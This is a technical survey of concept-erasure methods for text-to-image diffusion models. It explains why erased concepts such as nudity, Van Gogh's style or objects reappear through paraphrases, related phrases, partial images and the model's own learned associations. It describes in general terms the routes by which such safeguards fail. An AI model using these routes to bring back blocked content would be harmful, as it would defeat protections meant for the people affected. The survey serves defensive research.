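# Reappearance of Erased Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models, and Feedback Methods That Correct It

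## How text-to-image diffusion works and what erasing a concept changes

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Most researchers in this area experiment on Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights are public. It was trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web, so it can draw many things that some people don't want it to draw, such as nudity, gore, the style of a living painter, or a trademarked character. Concept erasure is any change to a model's weights, or to its computation during generation, that aims to stop it from drawing one of these things, called the target concept. The target often appears in images anyway, which is called reappearance. This happens even with prompts that neither name the target nor hint at it.

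Erasure became attractive because the alternatives worked poorly. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blanked out unsafe images, but anyone with the code could switch it off. Its developers then removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 prompts. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0.

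### One prompt, from words to picture

A text encoder splits a prompt, such as "a car parked outside a church", into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a sequence of vectors called the text embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder mixes information between positions, so the vector for "parked" also contains some information about "car". Deleting one word's vector therefore does not fully remove that word's meaning from the embedding.

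Generation starts from random numbers set by a seed. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the model produces the same image, so researchers can compare a picture before and after erasure. The random numbers fill a grid called the latent image, which is smaller than the final picture's pixel grid. A denoiser, which is a U-Net in older models and a transformer in many newer ones, then predicts the noise in the latent image. It learned to do this by training on real images with known noise added. The sampler subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and the cycle repeats, typically 30 to 50 times. The broad layout tends to settle in the early steps and the detail in the later ones. After the last step, a decoder converts the latent image to pixels.

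Text enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each place in the half-formed image produces a query vector q. Each token's vector c produces a key, k = W_k c, and a value, v = W_v c, where W_k and W_v are matrices of learned weights. The layer compares queries with keys, and a softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one:

attention map A = softmax(q kᵀ), output = A v

Most implementations also divide the product by a constant before the softmax. The attention map determines where in the image a token acts, and the value determines what the token contributes there. For "car", the map has high weights over the region where the car is forming. *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) relies on how closely these maps follow the layout of the picture.

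The denoiser also has self-attention layers, which pass information between parts of the image without using the text. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Self-attention contributed to the car's features in both cases, while cross-attention contributed only when the prompt contained the word.

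Most systems then exaggerate the effect of the text, using a technique called classifier-free guidance. At every step the denoiser makes two predictions, and the sampler combines them:

e = e(x, ∅) + w [e(x, c) − e(x, ∅)]

Here x is the current noisy image and c is now the embedding of the whole prompt. e(x, ∅) is the noise predicted with empty text, which leads towards a plausible picture that builds on what x already contains. e(x, c) is the noise predicted with the prompt. The difference in brackets is what the prompt adds, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. At w = 1 the formula reduces to e(x, c). Experiments on erasure commonly set w to 7.5, which makes the prompt's effect much stronger than it is in the denoiser's own prediction. Users can also replace the empty text with a "negative prompt", and the sampler then moves away from whatever that prompt names.

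### What each family of methods changes

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the 2023 method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, turns guidance around and trains the result into the weights. The aim is a model whose probability for an image x is the original probability divided by P(c|x)^η, the original model's estimate that x shows the target concept c, raised to a power η. Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule gives a target for the noise prediction:

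new e(x, c) ← e(x, ∅) − η [e(x, c) − e(x, ∅)]

Every term on the right-hand side comes from a frozen copy of the original model. Training needs no photographs, because the model being trained generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once with empty text. Each update adjusts the trainable weights to bring the model's own prediction closer to the combination of these two, and a thousand updates are enough. With η = 1, the new prediction is as far from the empty-text prediction as the old one was, but on the opposite side. If the empty-text prediction has barely moved, guidance then multiplies this reversed difference by w, and naming the concept pushes the image away from that concept.

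The effect of erasure depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it works mostly when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u trains the rest of the denoiser and acts more globally. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh, ESD-x barely changed images in other painters' styles, while ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from them. They chose ESD-u for nudity because prompts that never mention nudity can still produce it. They also tested different erasure strengths, set by η, in nudity-erased models. η = 1 removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

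A second family skips training and solves for new weights with linear algebra. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrites the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Write W₀ for an old matrix, t for the embedding of a target, g for the embedding of a substitute and p for the embedding of a concept to preserve. The new matrix W minimises

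Σ ‖W t − W₀ g‖² + Σ ‖W p − W₀ p‖²

so that a target's name yields the keys and values of its substitute, while preserved names keep their own. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, for instance, the substitute can be just "art". For nudity it is the empty prompt. The minimum has an exact formula:

W = (Σ W₀ g tᵀ + Σ W₀ p pᵀ)(Σ t tᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

The edit takes less than a minute. Erasing 100 artists at once kept image quality close to the original model's, but erasing 500 degraded general image quality severely, even with the preservation terms. UCE is old by the field's standards, but *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline because it applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

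Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and add small trained modules. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) puts an "eraser" after each cross-attention layer, which adds a correction to the layer's output. Together, the erasers amount to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters. They are trained towards the same reversed-guidance target as ESD, with a penalty that pushes the correction to zero outside the region where the attention map locates the concept. Training alternates between updating the erasers and optimising an artificial prompt to bring the concept back, so that the erasers are also trained on wordings other than the concept's plain name.

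Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) trains nothing at all. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, have the denoiser make a third prediction at each step, for a text s listing unwanted content, and change the guidance formula to

e = e(x, ∅) + w [e(x, c) − e(x, ∅) − μ (e(x, s) − e(x, ∅))]

The factor μ has a separate value for each number in the latent image, and is zero wherever a threshold test indicates that the prompt is not leading towards the unwanted content. In most settings, the correction starts only after some warm-up steps, to preserve the overall composition.

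*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the text embedding instead. It collects the embeddings of unwanted phrases and treats the space they span as the concept. It then leaves out each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the others lies from that space. If the distance grows noticeably, the omitted token was pulling the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE removes that token's component inside the unwanted space and keeps the rest within the space spanned by the prompt. It also weakens related features in the latent image, and it works with transformer denoisers as well as U-Nets. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts from the whole text embedding rather than from selected tokens.

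The methods from 2022 to 2024 are now mostly baselines, and two successors from 2026 show how the work has developed. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) presents CARE, which subtracts from each cross-attention value the part that points along the target concept. An earlier method, AdaVD, did the same, but CARE first adjusts the direction to spare a small set of concepts worth keeping. Without that adjustment, erasing a cartoon dog would also remove some of what it shares with other cartoon animals. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead works on the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the image separately. It compares activations under a prompt with the target and a prompt without it, and overwrites those that differ.

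Results for AdaVD are hard to compare across papers. When Sun and colleagues tested it on nudity, it left 582 of 665 detections and severely damaged ordinary images. Upman and colleagues report good results for AdaVD, and better ones for CARE, on characters, art styles and celebrities. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether AdaVD suits those tasks but fails on nudity, or whether one group used the wrong settings.

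### How researchers measure erasure

Concept erasure has two goals. Completeness is how thoroughly the target disappears, including under paraphrased prompts, and locality is how well the model preserves everything else. Xiong and colleagues write both as bounds on probabilities. The chance that an image contains the target must stay below a small ε, and the chance that it contains any other concept must change by no more than a small tolerance. No method can meet the locality condition literally, since a model that stops drawing cars will also draw fewer wheels, but the condition is still clear enough as a goal.

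The usual test of whether a method has completely erased unsafe content is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with SLD. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. The researchers searched an image site for 26 keywords in seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content, and collected the prompts behind the matching images. Most of the prompts look harmless, and an automatic toxicity score flagged only 1.5% of them, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39% of the time.

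The counts come from two detectors, NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, and Q16, which judges inappropriateness more broadly. Both make errors. SLD at its strongest setting brought the 39% down to 9%, but the combined classifier flags innocent pictures at about that rate, so the figure can't show how much bad content was left. Counts also vary between research groups. Before any erasure, NudeNet's total on I2P was 796 for Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 743 for Huang and colleagues, and 665 for Sun and colleagues, who used version 1.5 of the model. ESD cut these to 134, 139 and 123. The proportional reductions are similar, but comparing raw counts across papers means little.

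To test whether an object has been erased, researchers generate many pictures of the erased class and check how often a vision model still recognises it. In the UCE paper, an image classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of UCE's images and 12.6% of ESD-u's, averaged over ten classes, against 78.2% for the unedited model. ESD-u did worst on "church". The classifier still recognised 54.2% of those images, and the erasure had sometimes removed little more than the crosses. Huang and colleagues used ten different classes and an object detector, GroundingDINO. In their test the two methods tied at 17.1%, with Receler at 14.9% and the original model at 96.1%, and the rates for ESD and UCE more than doubled when the prompts described the target in other words. Part of the gap between the two studies must come from the different classes, and part probably comes from using a detector instead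 of a classifier. A classifier scored on its top answer has to give one label for the whole picture, so it can miss a small car at the back of a street scene, while an object detector searches for the car anywhere in the frame.

The same recognition rate measures locality when it is taken over classes that were not erased. In the UCE paper's test, ESD-u lowered this rate from 78.2% to 63.2%, and UCE left it about the same.

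For general image quality the standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers pass two sets of images through a recognition network, summarise each set of outputs by its mean m and covariance S, and compute

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

A lower value means the two sets of images are more alike. The comparison set is usually photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, with about 30,000 of its captions used as prompts. Some papers use the original model's own images instead, which gives much smaller values. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt by computing the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two. A high score is good on COCO captions, because it shows that the model still follows ordinary prompts, but on prompts that name the target a low score is good, because the target is no longer in the image. Papers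 scale the score differently. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, scores 0.1592 in the ESD paper and 31.32 in the UCE paper.

Erasing nudity with ESD-u improved FID from 14.50 to 13.68, possibly because COCO contains no nudity, as Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues suggest. FID and the CLIP score are both averages over thousands of images, so neither would reveal a target concept that appears only occasionally.

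### What the text never mentioned

All these methods locate the target concept through words. UCE changes what the concept's name retrieves, SLD and SAFREE start from a list of phrases, and CARE records the values that the name produces. ESD-u alters layers that don't take the prompt as input, and ActErase overwrites activations in such layers, but both determine what to change by running the model on text that names the concept. All these methods therefore mainly weaken a link between text and image.

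Generated images contain many things that are not in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues note in the UCE paper that a prompt for roses usually yields red ones and a prompt for a doctor usually yields a man. The I2P prompts show the same effect on a larger scale, since they contain few offensive words but yield many offensive images. The guidance formula also allows this. Once a few steps have formed a car-like shape in x, the empty-text term e(x, ∅) will keep refining that shape regardless of the prompt, partly through self-attention. Xiong and colleagues use the term latent concept persistence for cases where the text no longer carries the concept but the denoiser's learned associations supply it. A model that no longer responds to the word "tree" may still draw trees for the prompt "a road", because many of the roads it trained on had trees beside them.

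## How other words in the prompt bring an erased concept back

Prompts often still convey the erased concept through words that the erasure didn't cover. A prompt may paraphrase the target, such as by calling an airplane "a sleek jetliner", or mention something closely associated with it, such as a starry night when the target is Van Gogh's style. Even when a prompt names the target, editing only the name can leave some of its meaning in the neighbouring words.

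### Paraphrases

Xiong and colleagues compared plain and paraphrased prompts. They took the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures of animals and vehicles, and erased each class in turn from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The plain prompts were "A photo of" followed by the class name. The paraphrases, written by ChatGPT, described the object without naming it, as in "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies". The table gives the percentage of images in which an object detector, OWL-ViT, still found the erased object, averaged over the ten classes. It also includes AC (Ablating Concepts), which fine-tunes the model to draw a substitute when the prompt names the target, and MACE (Mass Concept Erasure), which adds small trained modules, as Receler does.

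| Method | Plain prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.1% | 87.2% |
| ESD-x | 22.2% | 63.2% |
| ESD-u | 12.5% | 39.4% |
| AC | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% |

Four of the methods perform similarly on plain prompts, leaving the erased object in 0.4% to 3.3% of images, but on paraphrases they leave it in 10.0% to 47.6%. AC erases more reliably than ESD-u on plain prompts but less reliably on paraphrases. Results for single classes vary even more. AC removed the bird from every plain-prompt image but left one in 82% of images from paraphrases, and UCE went from 0% to 54% on automobiles. The unedited model drew the object for only 87.2% of the paraphrases, so ESD-x's 63.2% is nearly three-quarters of the unedited model's rate.

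The order of the two best methods is less certain. The published paraphrase rates for single classes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 images per class. If so, Receler's lead over MACE is only 19 images out of 500.

A plain prompt mostly repeats the text that the method used for the erasure, so a good score shows little more than that the edit worked on its own input. The algebra of closed-form methods such as UCE makes this concrete. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, write the objective of these methods, give or take small variations, as

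‖W t − W₀ g‖² + ‖W − W₀‖²

Here t is again the target's vector, g the substitute's vector and W₀ the old key or value matrix. The second term keeps the new matrix W close to the old one. With a single target, the solution changes the layer's output for any token vector c to

W c = W₀ c + s W₀ (g − t), where s = tᵀc / (1 + tᵀt)

The number s measures how far c points in the direction of t. When c is the target's own vector and tᵀt is large, s is close to one, and the output is almost exactly the substitute's. The vector for a word like "jetliner" only partly overlaps with the one for "airplane", so the layer moves the output only part of the way to the substitute's. For a vector at right angles to t, the output doesn't change.

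Gradient training of the same matrices behaves roughly the same way, because each update acts along the token vectors of the training prompts. Receler's artificial training prompts cover more directions than the concept's name alone, which is probably why paraphrases revive the concept less often in Receler than in most of the other methods.

### Related concepts

A prompt can also produce the target concept without naming it. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, erased "Van Gogh style" with SPM (Semi-Permeable Membrane), another method that adds a small trained module. The prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a painting in his style. *The Starry Night* is one of Van Gogh's best-known works, so the phrase and the style often occur together in the training data. The same happens with objects. Given a prompt about a guitarist in front of "a landmark of Paris",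 the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe.

Fuchi and Takagi made this a separate criterion in their benchmark, EraseEval, and applied it to 11 methods and 18 concepts. For most concepts, the language model GPT-4o wrote prompts that avoid the target's name but should still lead to it, for example by describing Snoopy as the dog in *Peanuts*. They selected prompts for which the unedited model did draw the target. They then generated five images per prompt with the unedited model and five with the erased one, and computed

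M₂ = λ cos(v, v′)

where v and v′ are an image encoder's vectors for the two models' images. The factor λ is zero if both GPT-4o's caption and a second vision model, PaliGemma, report the target in the erased model's image, and one otherwise. A high score therefore requires an image without the target that still resembles the original in other respects.

For Van Gogh, seven of the eleven methods, including ESD, AC, SPM and MACE, scored exactly zero on the related prompts, which means that both checks found his style in every image. When the prompts named Van Gogh, the same seven scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on a similar measure based on captions. UCE scored 0.008 and Receler 0.23 on the related prompts. SDD had the highest score, 0.58, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model's CLIP score on ordinary captions fell to about a third of the original's. The damaged model may have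 avoided Van Gogh's style simply because it no longer followed prompts.

The results depend heavily on the concept. Ten of the eleven methods scored above 0.7 on Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator. His style may be harder to evoke indirectly, but a vision model that failed to recognise it would also give high scores. Celebrities and copyrighted characters mostly scored higher than famous painters, though on indirect prompts for Donald Trump, ESD scored zero and SPM scored 0.76. With so few images per prompt, small differences between methods mean little, but seven zeros for Van Gogh are hard to attribute to chance.

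EraseEval treats the image model as a black box, so it can't show where the model associates "starry night" with Van Gogh. The text encoder may give "starry night" a vector that already contains information about Van Gogh, in which case a better edit of the text could remove it. Or the denoiser may have learned to draw starry nights in his style, which would be latent concept persistence.

### Longer prompts that name the target

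A prompt can bring an erased concept back even when it uses the concept's name. In the CIFAR-10 test, AC left no cats in the images from plain prompts. Fuchi and Takagi had GPT-4o write short prompts that described fantastical scenes and contained the word "cat", and their two checks found a cat in every image from both AC and ESD. The groups used different implementations and detectors, so the wording of the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

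Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to a "non-zero alignment residual", ‖W t − W₀ g‖², which is the squared distance after the edit between the layer's output for the target and its old output for the substitute. In the single-target formula, the residual comes from the 1 in the denominator of s, which keeps s slightly below one even when c = t. The output therefore retains a remnant of the original meaning, equal to W₀(t − g)/(1 + tᵀt). Chen and colleagues argue that the mismatch grows with complex prompts, which give the target's tokens vectors unlike those in the edit.

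Their method, ErasePro, makes W t = W₀ g a strict condition and finds the smallest change to the matrix that satisfies it:

W = W₀ + W₀(G − T)(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ

T and G hold the vectors of all targets and substitutes as columns. ErasePro also edits more layers than UCE, starting in the text encoder and ending in the U-Net's cross-attention. It solves for the new weights of one layer, then runs the target's text through the edited layer to get the input for the next. By the time it reaches the cross-attention, the target's vectors have moved most of the way to the substitute's, so the changes there can be small. The "zero" applies only to each layer's objective, because the network also has connections that carry a layer's input around it unchanged.

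To test prompts that name the target, Chen and colleagues replaced "naked" with "clothed" and generated 200 images from ten prompts written by GPT-4o. CLIP still classified 99% of UCE's images as the target, compared with 64% for AC and none for ErasePro. For art styles, the rate was zero for all three methods. Across six objects and characters, UCE averaged 14.8%, all of it from one awkward replacement, "man" with "dog".

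Chen and colleagues also counted exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts, which are a better test of ordinary wording. They found 1,234 before erasure, 372 with UCE, and 224 or 180 with ErasePro, depending on its strength. The stronger setting gave somewhat worse image quality than UCE. For these tests, they modified the algorithm and replaced "nudity" with an empty prompt.

The zero-residual condition probably contributes little to the improvement. For a single target, it only removes the 1 from the denominator of s, which hardly matters when tᵀt is large. It is also exact only for the text used in the edit, and for any other vector the result still depends on the overlap with t. The residual can be larger when one edit covers many concepts, but editing the text encoder layer by layer seems a more likely reason for the improvement. Chen and colleagues compare only complete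 methods, so we can't separate the two effects using their figures.

### How a word's meaning spreads, and what TEA changes

The text encoder is a promising place to intervene because a word's meaning spreads to other words' vectors there before it reaches the denoiser. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the prompt "a nude woman in a forest". In CLIP's text encoder, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. "Woman" and "forest" come after "nude", so their vectors contain some of its meaning, as does the final position's vector, which summarises the whole prompt. The T5 text encoder, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses alongside CLIP encoders, passes information in both directions, so the meaning of "nude" can reach every position.

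TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) retrains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged. For nudity, a language model wrote 50 prompts with the concept and five safe counterparts for each. For example, "topless woman in garden" is paired with "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small network, the discriminator, learns to classify which kind of prompt a single token's vector came from. Its training alternates with that of the encoder, which learns to produce vectors that the discriminator classifies as safe. A second loss keeps the vectors of the safe prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds on one GPU.

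TEA applies the discriminator to every word, including words like "woman" that both prompts share. To see whether this matters, Farashah and colleagues trained a second version only on the words they had marked as carrying the concept in each training prompt. They tested both versions on three sets of prompts that people had built or searched for to get past safeguards. On average, the second version produced nudity for 11.8% of the prompts and the full version for 1.1%. On one set, the rates were 28.3% and 1.2%. The training was otherwise the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that the other words carry enough of the concept to revive it.

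The comparison with earlier methods supports the same conclusion. On the same three sets, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 92.6% of prompts. The rate was 55.6% with SAFREE, which edits only selected tokens, and 43.4% with UCE. On the I2P prompts, TEA reduced detections by more than 99%, to 8, though ordinary images matched their captions slightly less well. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA lowered the average for the three sets from 42.8% to 7.5%. These results are all for nudity. TEA's art-style tests used prompts that refer to the artist, so they don't show whether "starry night" would still bring back Van Gogh.

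Farashah and colleagues also derive a bound that shows what the alignment can achieve. Write R₁ for the chance that a prompt with the concept yields an image of it, and R₀ for the same chance with a safe prompt. Then

R₁ ≤ R₀ + d/2

where d/2 is the largest difference that any classifier in a chosen family can find between the two sets of text vectors, measured as the difference in how often it flags each set. The reasoning is short. The denoiser stays fixed and receives only these vectors, so if no classifier can separate the two sets, the denoiser can't draw the concept more often for one than for the other. The bound holds only for the kinds of prompts that went into the comparison, and the family has to include classifiers as complex as the denoiser's own response to the text. Farashah and colleagues checked the encoder with a linear classifier on averaged vectors. It separated the sets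 less well after training, but a more complex classifier might still find a difference.

The alignment reduces d but not R₀. In another experiment, Farashah and colleagues made the safe prompts by deleting the words for nudity without replacing them with words for clothing. The average rate on the three sets rose from 1.1% to 2.5%. They attribute the rise to captions such as "a woman taking a bath", which are still associated with nudity although they contain no word for it.

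## How the model's picture of a scene brings an erased concept back

In latent concept persistence, the denoiser's own associations bring back the erased concept. This can happen with any prompt that leaves part of the scene unspecified. Xiong and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a road.

### A road with trees

Semantic Surgery scores how strongly a prompt's embedding points towards the target concept, and subtracts the target's direction only if the score reaches a threshold. In one example with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the target was "tree" and the prompt was "a road". The prompt scored below the threshold, so its embedding went to the denoiser unchanged, and the image contained trees. Because Semantic Surgery doesn't alter the model's weights either, the unedited model would have drawn the same image from the same seed. The trees disappeared only in a second pass, which subtracted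 "tree" from the prompt's embedding because a detector had found trees in the first image.

Xiong and colleagues define the risk of this happening for a text embedding e as

R(e) = E [ max over c in C of 1(c appears in I) ], with I drawn from p(I | e)

R(e) is the probability that an image drawn from e contains at least one concept in C, the set of target concepts that persist after the text edit. The term 1(c appears in I) equals one if the image I contains the concept c and zero otherwise, so its maximum over C is one if the image contains any of these targets. E averages this maximum over all the images that the model could draw from e with different seeds.

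Suppose that 60% of a model's pictures for "a road" contain trees. With "tree" as the only target, R(e) is 0.6. If an erasure changes only how the model responds to the word "tree", it doesn't affect the pictures for "a road", and R(e) stays at 0.6. The same model could still get a perfect score on the usual tests by producing no trees for "a photo of a tree". Adding targets increases the risk. If "car" is also a target, and cars appear in half of the road pictures with trees and half of those without, R(e) rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

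For a single target, the average of R(e) over safe prompts is R₀ in the bound for TEA. R₀ is the part of the risk that aligning the text encoder does not remove.

As with "starry night" and Van Gogh, the denoiser may not be the only source of the association. CLIP's vector for "road" may contain a little of "tree", though too little to reach the threshold. The success of the second pass doesn't show where the association comes from, because subtracting "tree" can push a picture away from trees whether or not the text contained any. In either case, a check that looks for the target in the prompt will miss it.

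### Redirecting the text or making the concept unlikely

Whether an erasure can stop this kind of reappearance depends on what it changes in the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how text guides the image, so that the concept's name produces a different image. Destruction-based removal leaves the guidance intact but lowers the likelihood the model assigns to images of the concept.

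The difference is easiest to see in terms of probabilities. With classifier-free guidance, the model draws an image x with a probability roughly proportional to

P(x) · P(c|x)^w

where c is the prompt and w the guidance scale. P(x) is the image's likelihood without any text, and it corresponds to the empty-text prediction e(x, ∅). P(c|x) measures how well the image fits the prompt, and it corresponds to the difference e(x, c) − e(x, ∅), which guidance multiplies by w.

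Pure guidance-based avoidance changes only P("tree"|x). For the prompt "a road", the product contains only P(x) and P("a road"|x). Both are unchanged, so 60% of the invented model's road pictures still contain trees.

Destruction-based removal lowers P(x) for every image with a tree. P(x) is a factor in the product for every prompt, so the change also affects prompts that don't mention trees. If removal makes each image with trees a tenth as likely, the share of road pictures with trees falls from 60% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or about 13%. If it makes them a hundredth as likely, the share falls to about 1.5%. Of the two kinds of erasure, only this one should stop a concept from returning by association.

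The phrase "leaves the guidance intact" matters here. Written out, the guidance formula is

e = w e(x, c) − (w − 1) e(x, ∅)

so at w = 7.5 the empty-text prediction enters with a factor of −6.5. If training made only that prediction avoid trees, and left the prediction for "a road" as it was, the road prediction would lean towards trees by comparison. Guidance would then magnify the difference and make trees more likely. The change helps only if the predictions for other prompts shift along with the empty-text one, which keeps the difference between them the same.

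This kind of removal also makes locality harder to preserve. A model that assigns trees a low probability in general will draw worse forests and parks, and it may put something odd where the trees along a road would have been.

Most current methods, including ESD and UCE, erase a concept by changing how the model responds to text. According to *Set You Straight* (2025), fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how they modify the text-conditioned prediction. Because all prompts share the same weights, the training also shifts the predictions for other prompts somewhat, a side effect that designers usually try to keep small.

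Better locality can make an erased concept more likely to return through association. *UnGuide* (2025) combines the original model with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained to forget the concept. It uses the first few denoising steps to decide how strongly each should influence the image. The LoRA dominates when the prompt contains the erased concept, and the original model dominates when the prompt is unrelated. This protects unrelated images, but if trees have been erased and the method classes "a road" as unrelated, the original model will draw the road, presumably with its usual trees.

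Safe Latent Diffusion is a partial exception. Its extra prediction for the unwanted content also depends on the partly generated image, so it could respond to trees that aren't mentioned in the prompt if its threshold test detects them.

### Completing part of a picture

To find out which of the two models describes existing methods better, Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on 13 concepts and generated more than 100,000 images. The concepts were ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a golf ball, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Besides ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE, they tested four methods:

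- RECE solves for text embeddings that would still evoke the concept and edits the cross-attention layers to block those as well.
- STEREO trains against prompts designed to revive the concept.
- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on images of the concept, so that the model gets worse at producing them.
- The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on images of the concept, and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model.

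Two of the tests gave the erased model part of a picture that already showed the concept as visual context, along with an ordinary prompt that wasn't worded to get around the erasure. If the erasure had only steered the prompt away from the concept, this context should be enough to bring the concept back, but if it had made the concept itself unlikely, the model should have trouble continuing the picture.

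In the first test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the image. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The no-context column gives the rate when the erased model generated the whole image, and the last column gives the rate for concepts that were not the target.

| Method | No context | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Other concepts |
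|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With no context, all seven methods seem to work, and the best and worst differ by less than five percentage points. When another model had done the first tenth of the denoising, the object returned in about a third of the images or more with each of the first four methods. An image at that stage is still mostly noise with a rough layout, so the erased models must have supplied most of the detail. They could therefore still draw a church, even though the word "church" no longer made them draw one.

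RECE's result surprised the researchers because RECE had resisted better than UCE when they searched for text that revives the concept. But that extra protection lies entirely in the layers that process the text, and a half-formed church doesn't need to pass through them. The order of the first four methods fits this explanation. Only ESD-u changes layers outside cross-attention, where the image influences its own development. It had the lowest rate of the four after 10 steps, and five more steps of context raised its rate by only 4.4 points, compared with 19.4 for UCE.

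Erased concepts came back much less often with the last three methods, but these methods also damaged other concepts more. Damage alone can't explain the low rates of return, because even the gradient-ascent model generated recognisable versions of other concepts about half the time. Still, the pattern fits the expectation that lowering a concept's likelihood also harms nearby concepts.

In the second test, which used inpainting, the researchers masked a square in the middle of a finished picture of the concept and had the erased model fill the gap. The task-vector method had resisted adversarial text and had barely continued the half-formed images, but it filled the gap with recognisable parts of the erased concept. The CLIP score for the filled area was 25.9, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model. RECE scored 26.3 and UCE 26.9, while STEREO had the lowest score at 22.7. The standard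 deviations are between 2 and 3.5 points, so the ranking is only approximate.

The classifier recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of the inpainted images across the seven methods, and in 77.7% for the unedited model. These figures are less informative than the CLIP scores. The mask covered only about a fifth of the picture. The classifier probably saw the whole picture, and if so, it could often have recognised the object from the unmasked part.

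The difference between the two tests probably explains the task-vector method's uneven results. A finished picture with a hole in it gives the model clean edges, colours and textures to extend, which helps much more than a noisy layout. A model could continue a wall even if it is bad at developing a church from a rough shape. The task-vector method therefore doesn't fit neatly into either category, and neither does STEREO, whose rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% with five more steps of context.

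In another test, Lu and colleagues prompted the models with the concept's name at increasing strengths of erasure. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the concept degraded gradually and drifted towards a similar one. With ESD, the images changed more abruptly and became more varied, as expected if the name no longer guided the model. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing techniques steer away from a concept without removing the model's knowledge of it. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) supports this with a different kind of test, in which erased models could still generate images of concepts that had become hard to produce with text prompts.

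The road case differs from these tests in two ways. In the tests, the partial picture already showed the target, while a model that draws "a road" has to add the trees itself, which makes it harder for the concept to return. But the test prompts were for the erased concept, so the erasure was fully active, and with ESD the concept's name should even have pushed the image away from it. The prompt "a road" causes no such push. The tests therefore show that the model still has the knowledge needed to draw the concept and that visual context can activate it, but they don't measure how often an ordinary scene will do so.

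### How common it is, and which concepts are prone to it

No one seems to have directly measured how often an erased concept appears when the prompt neither names nor describes it. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the road case with a single pair of images and give no rate for similar prompts.

The closest evidence in the Semantic Surgery paper comes from running the method without its visual check. A detector still found the erased object in 4.0% of images from plain prompts and 6.4% of images from paraphrases, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On the I2P prompts, there were 47 detections of nudity, compared with 751 for the unedited model. The paper treats the remaining nudity as a case of latent concept persistence.

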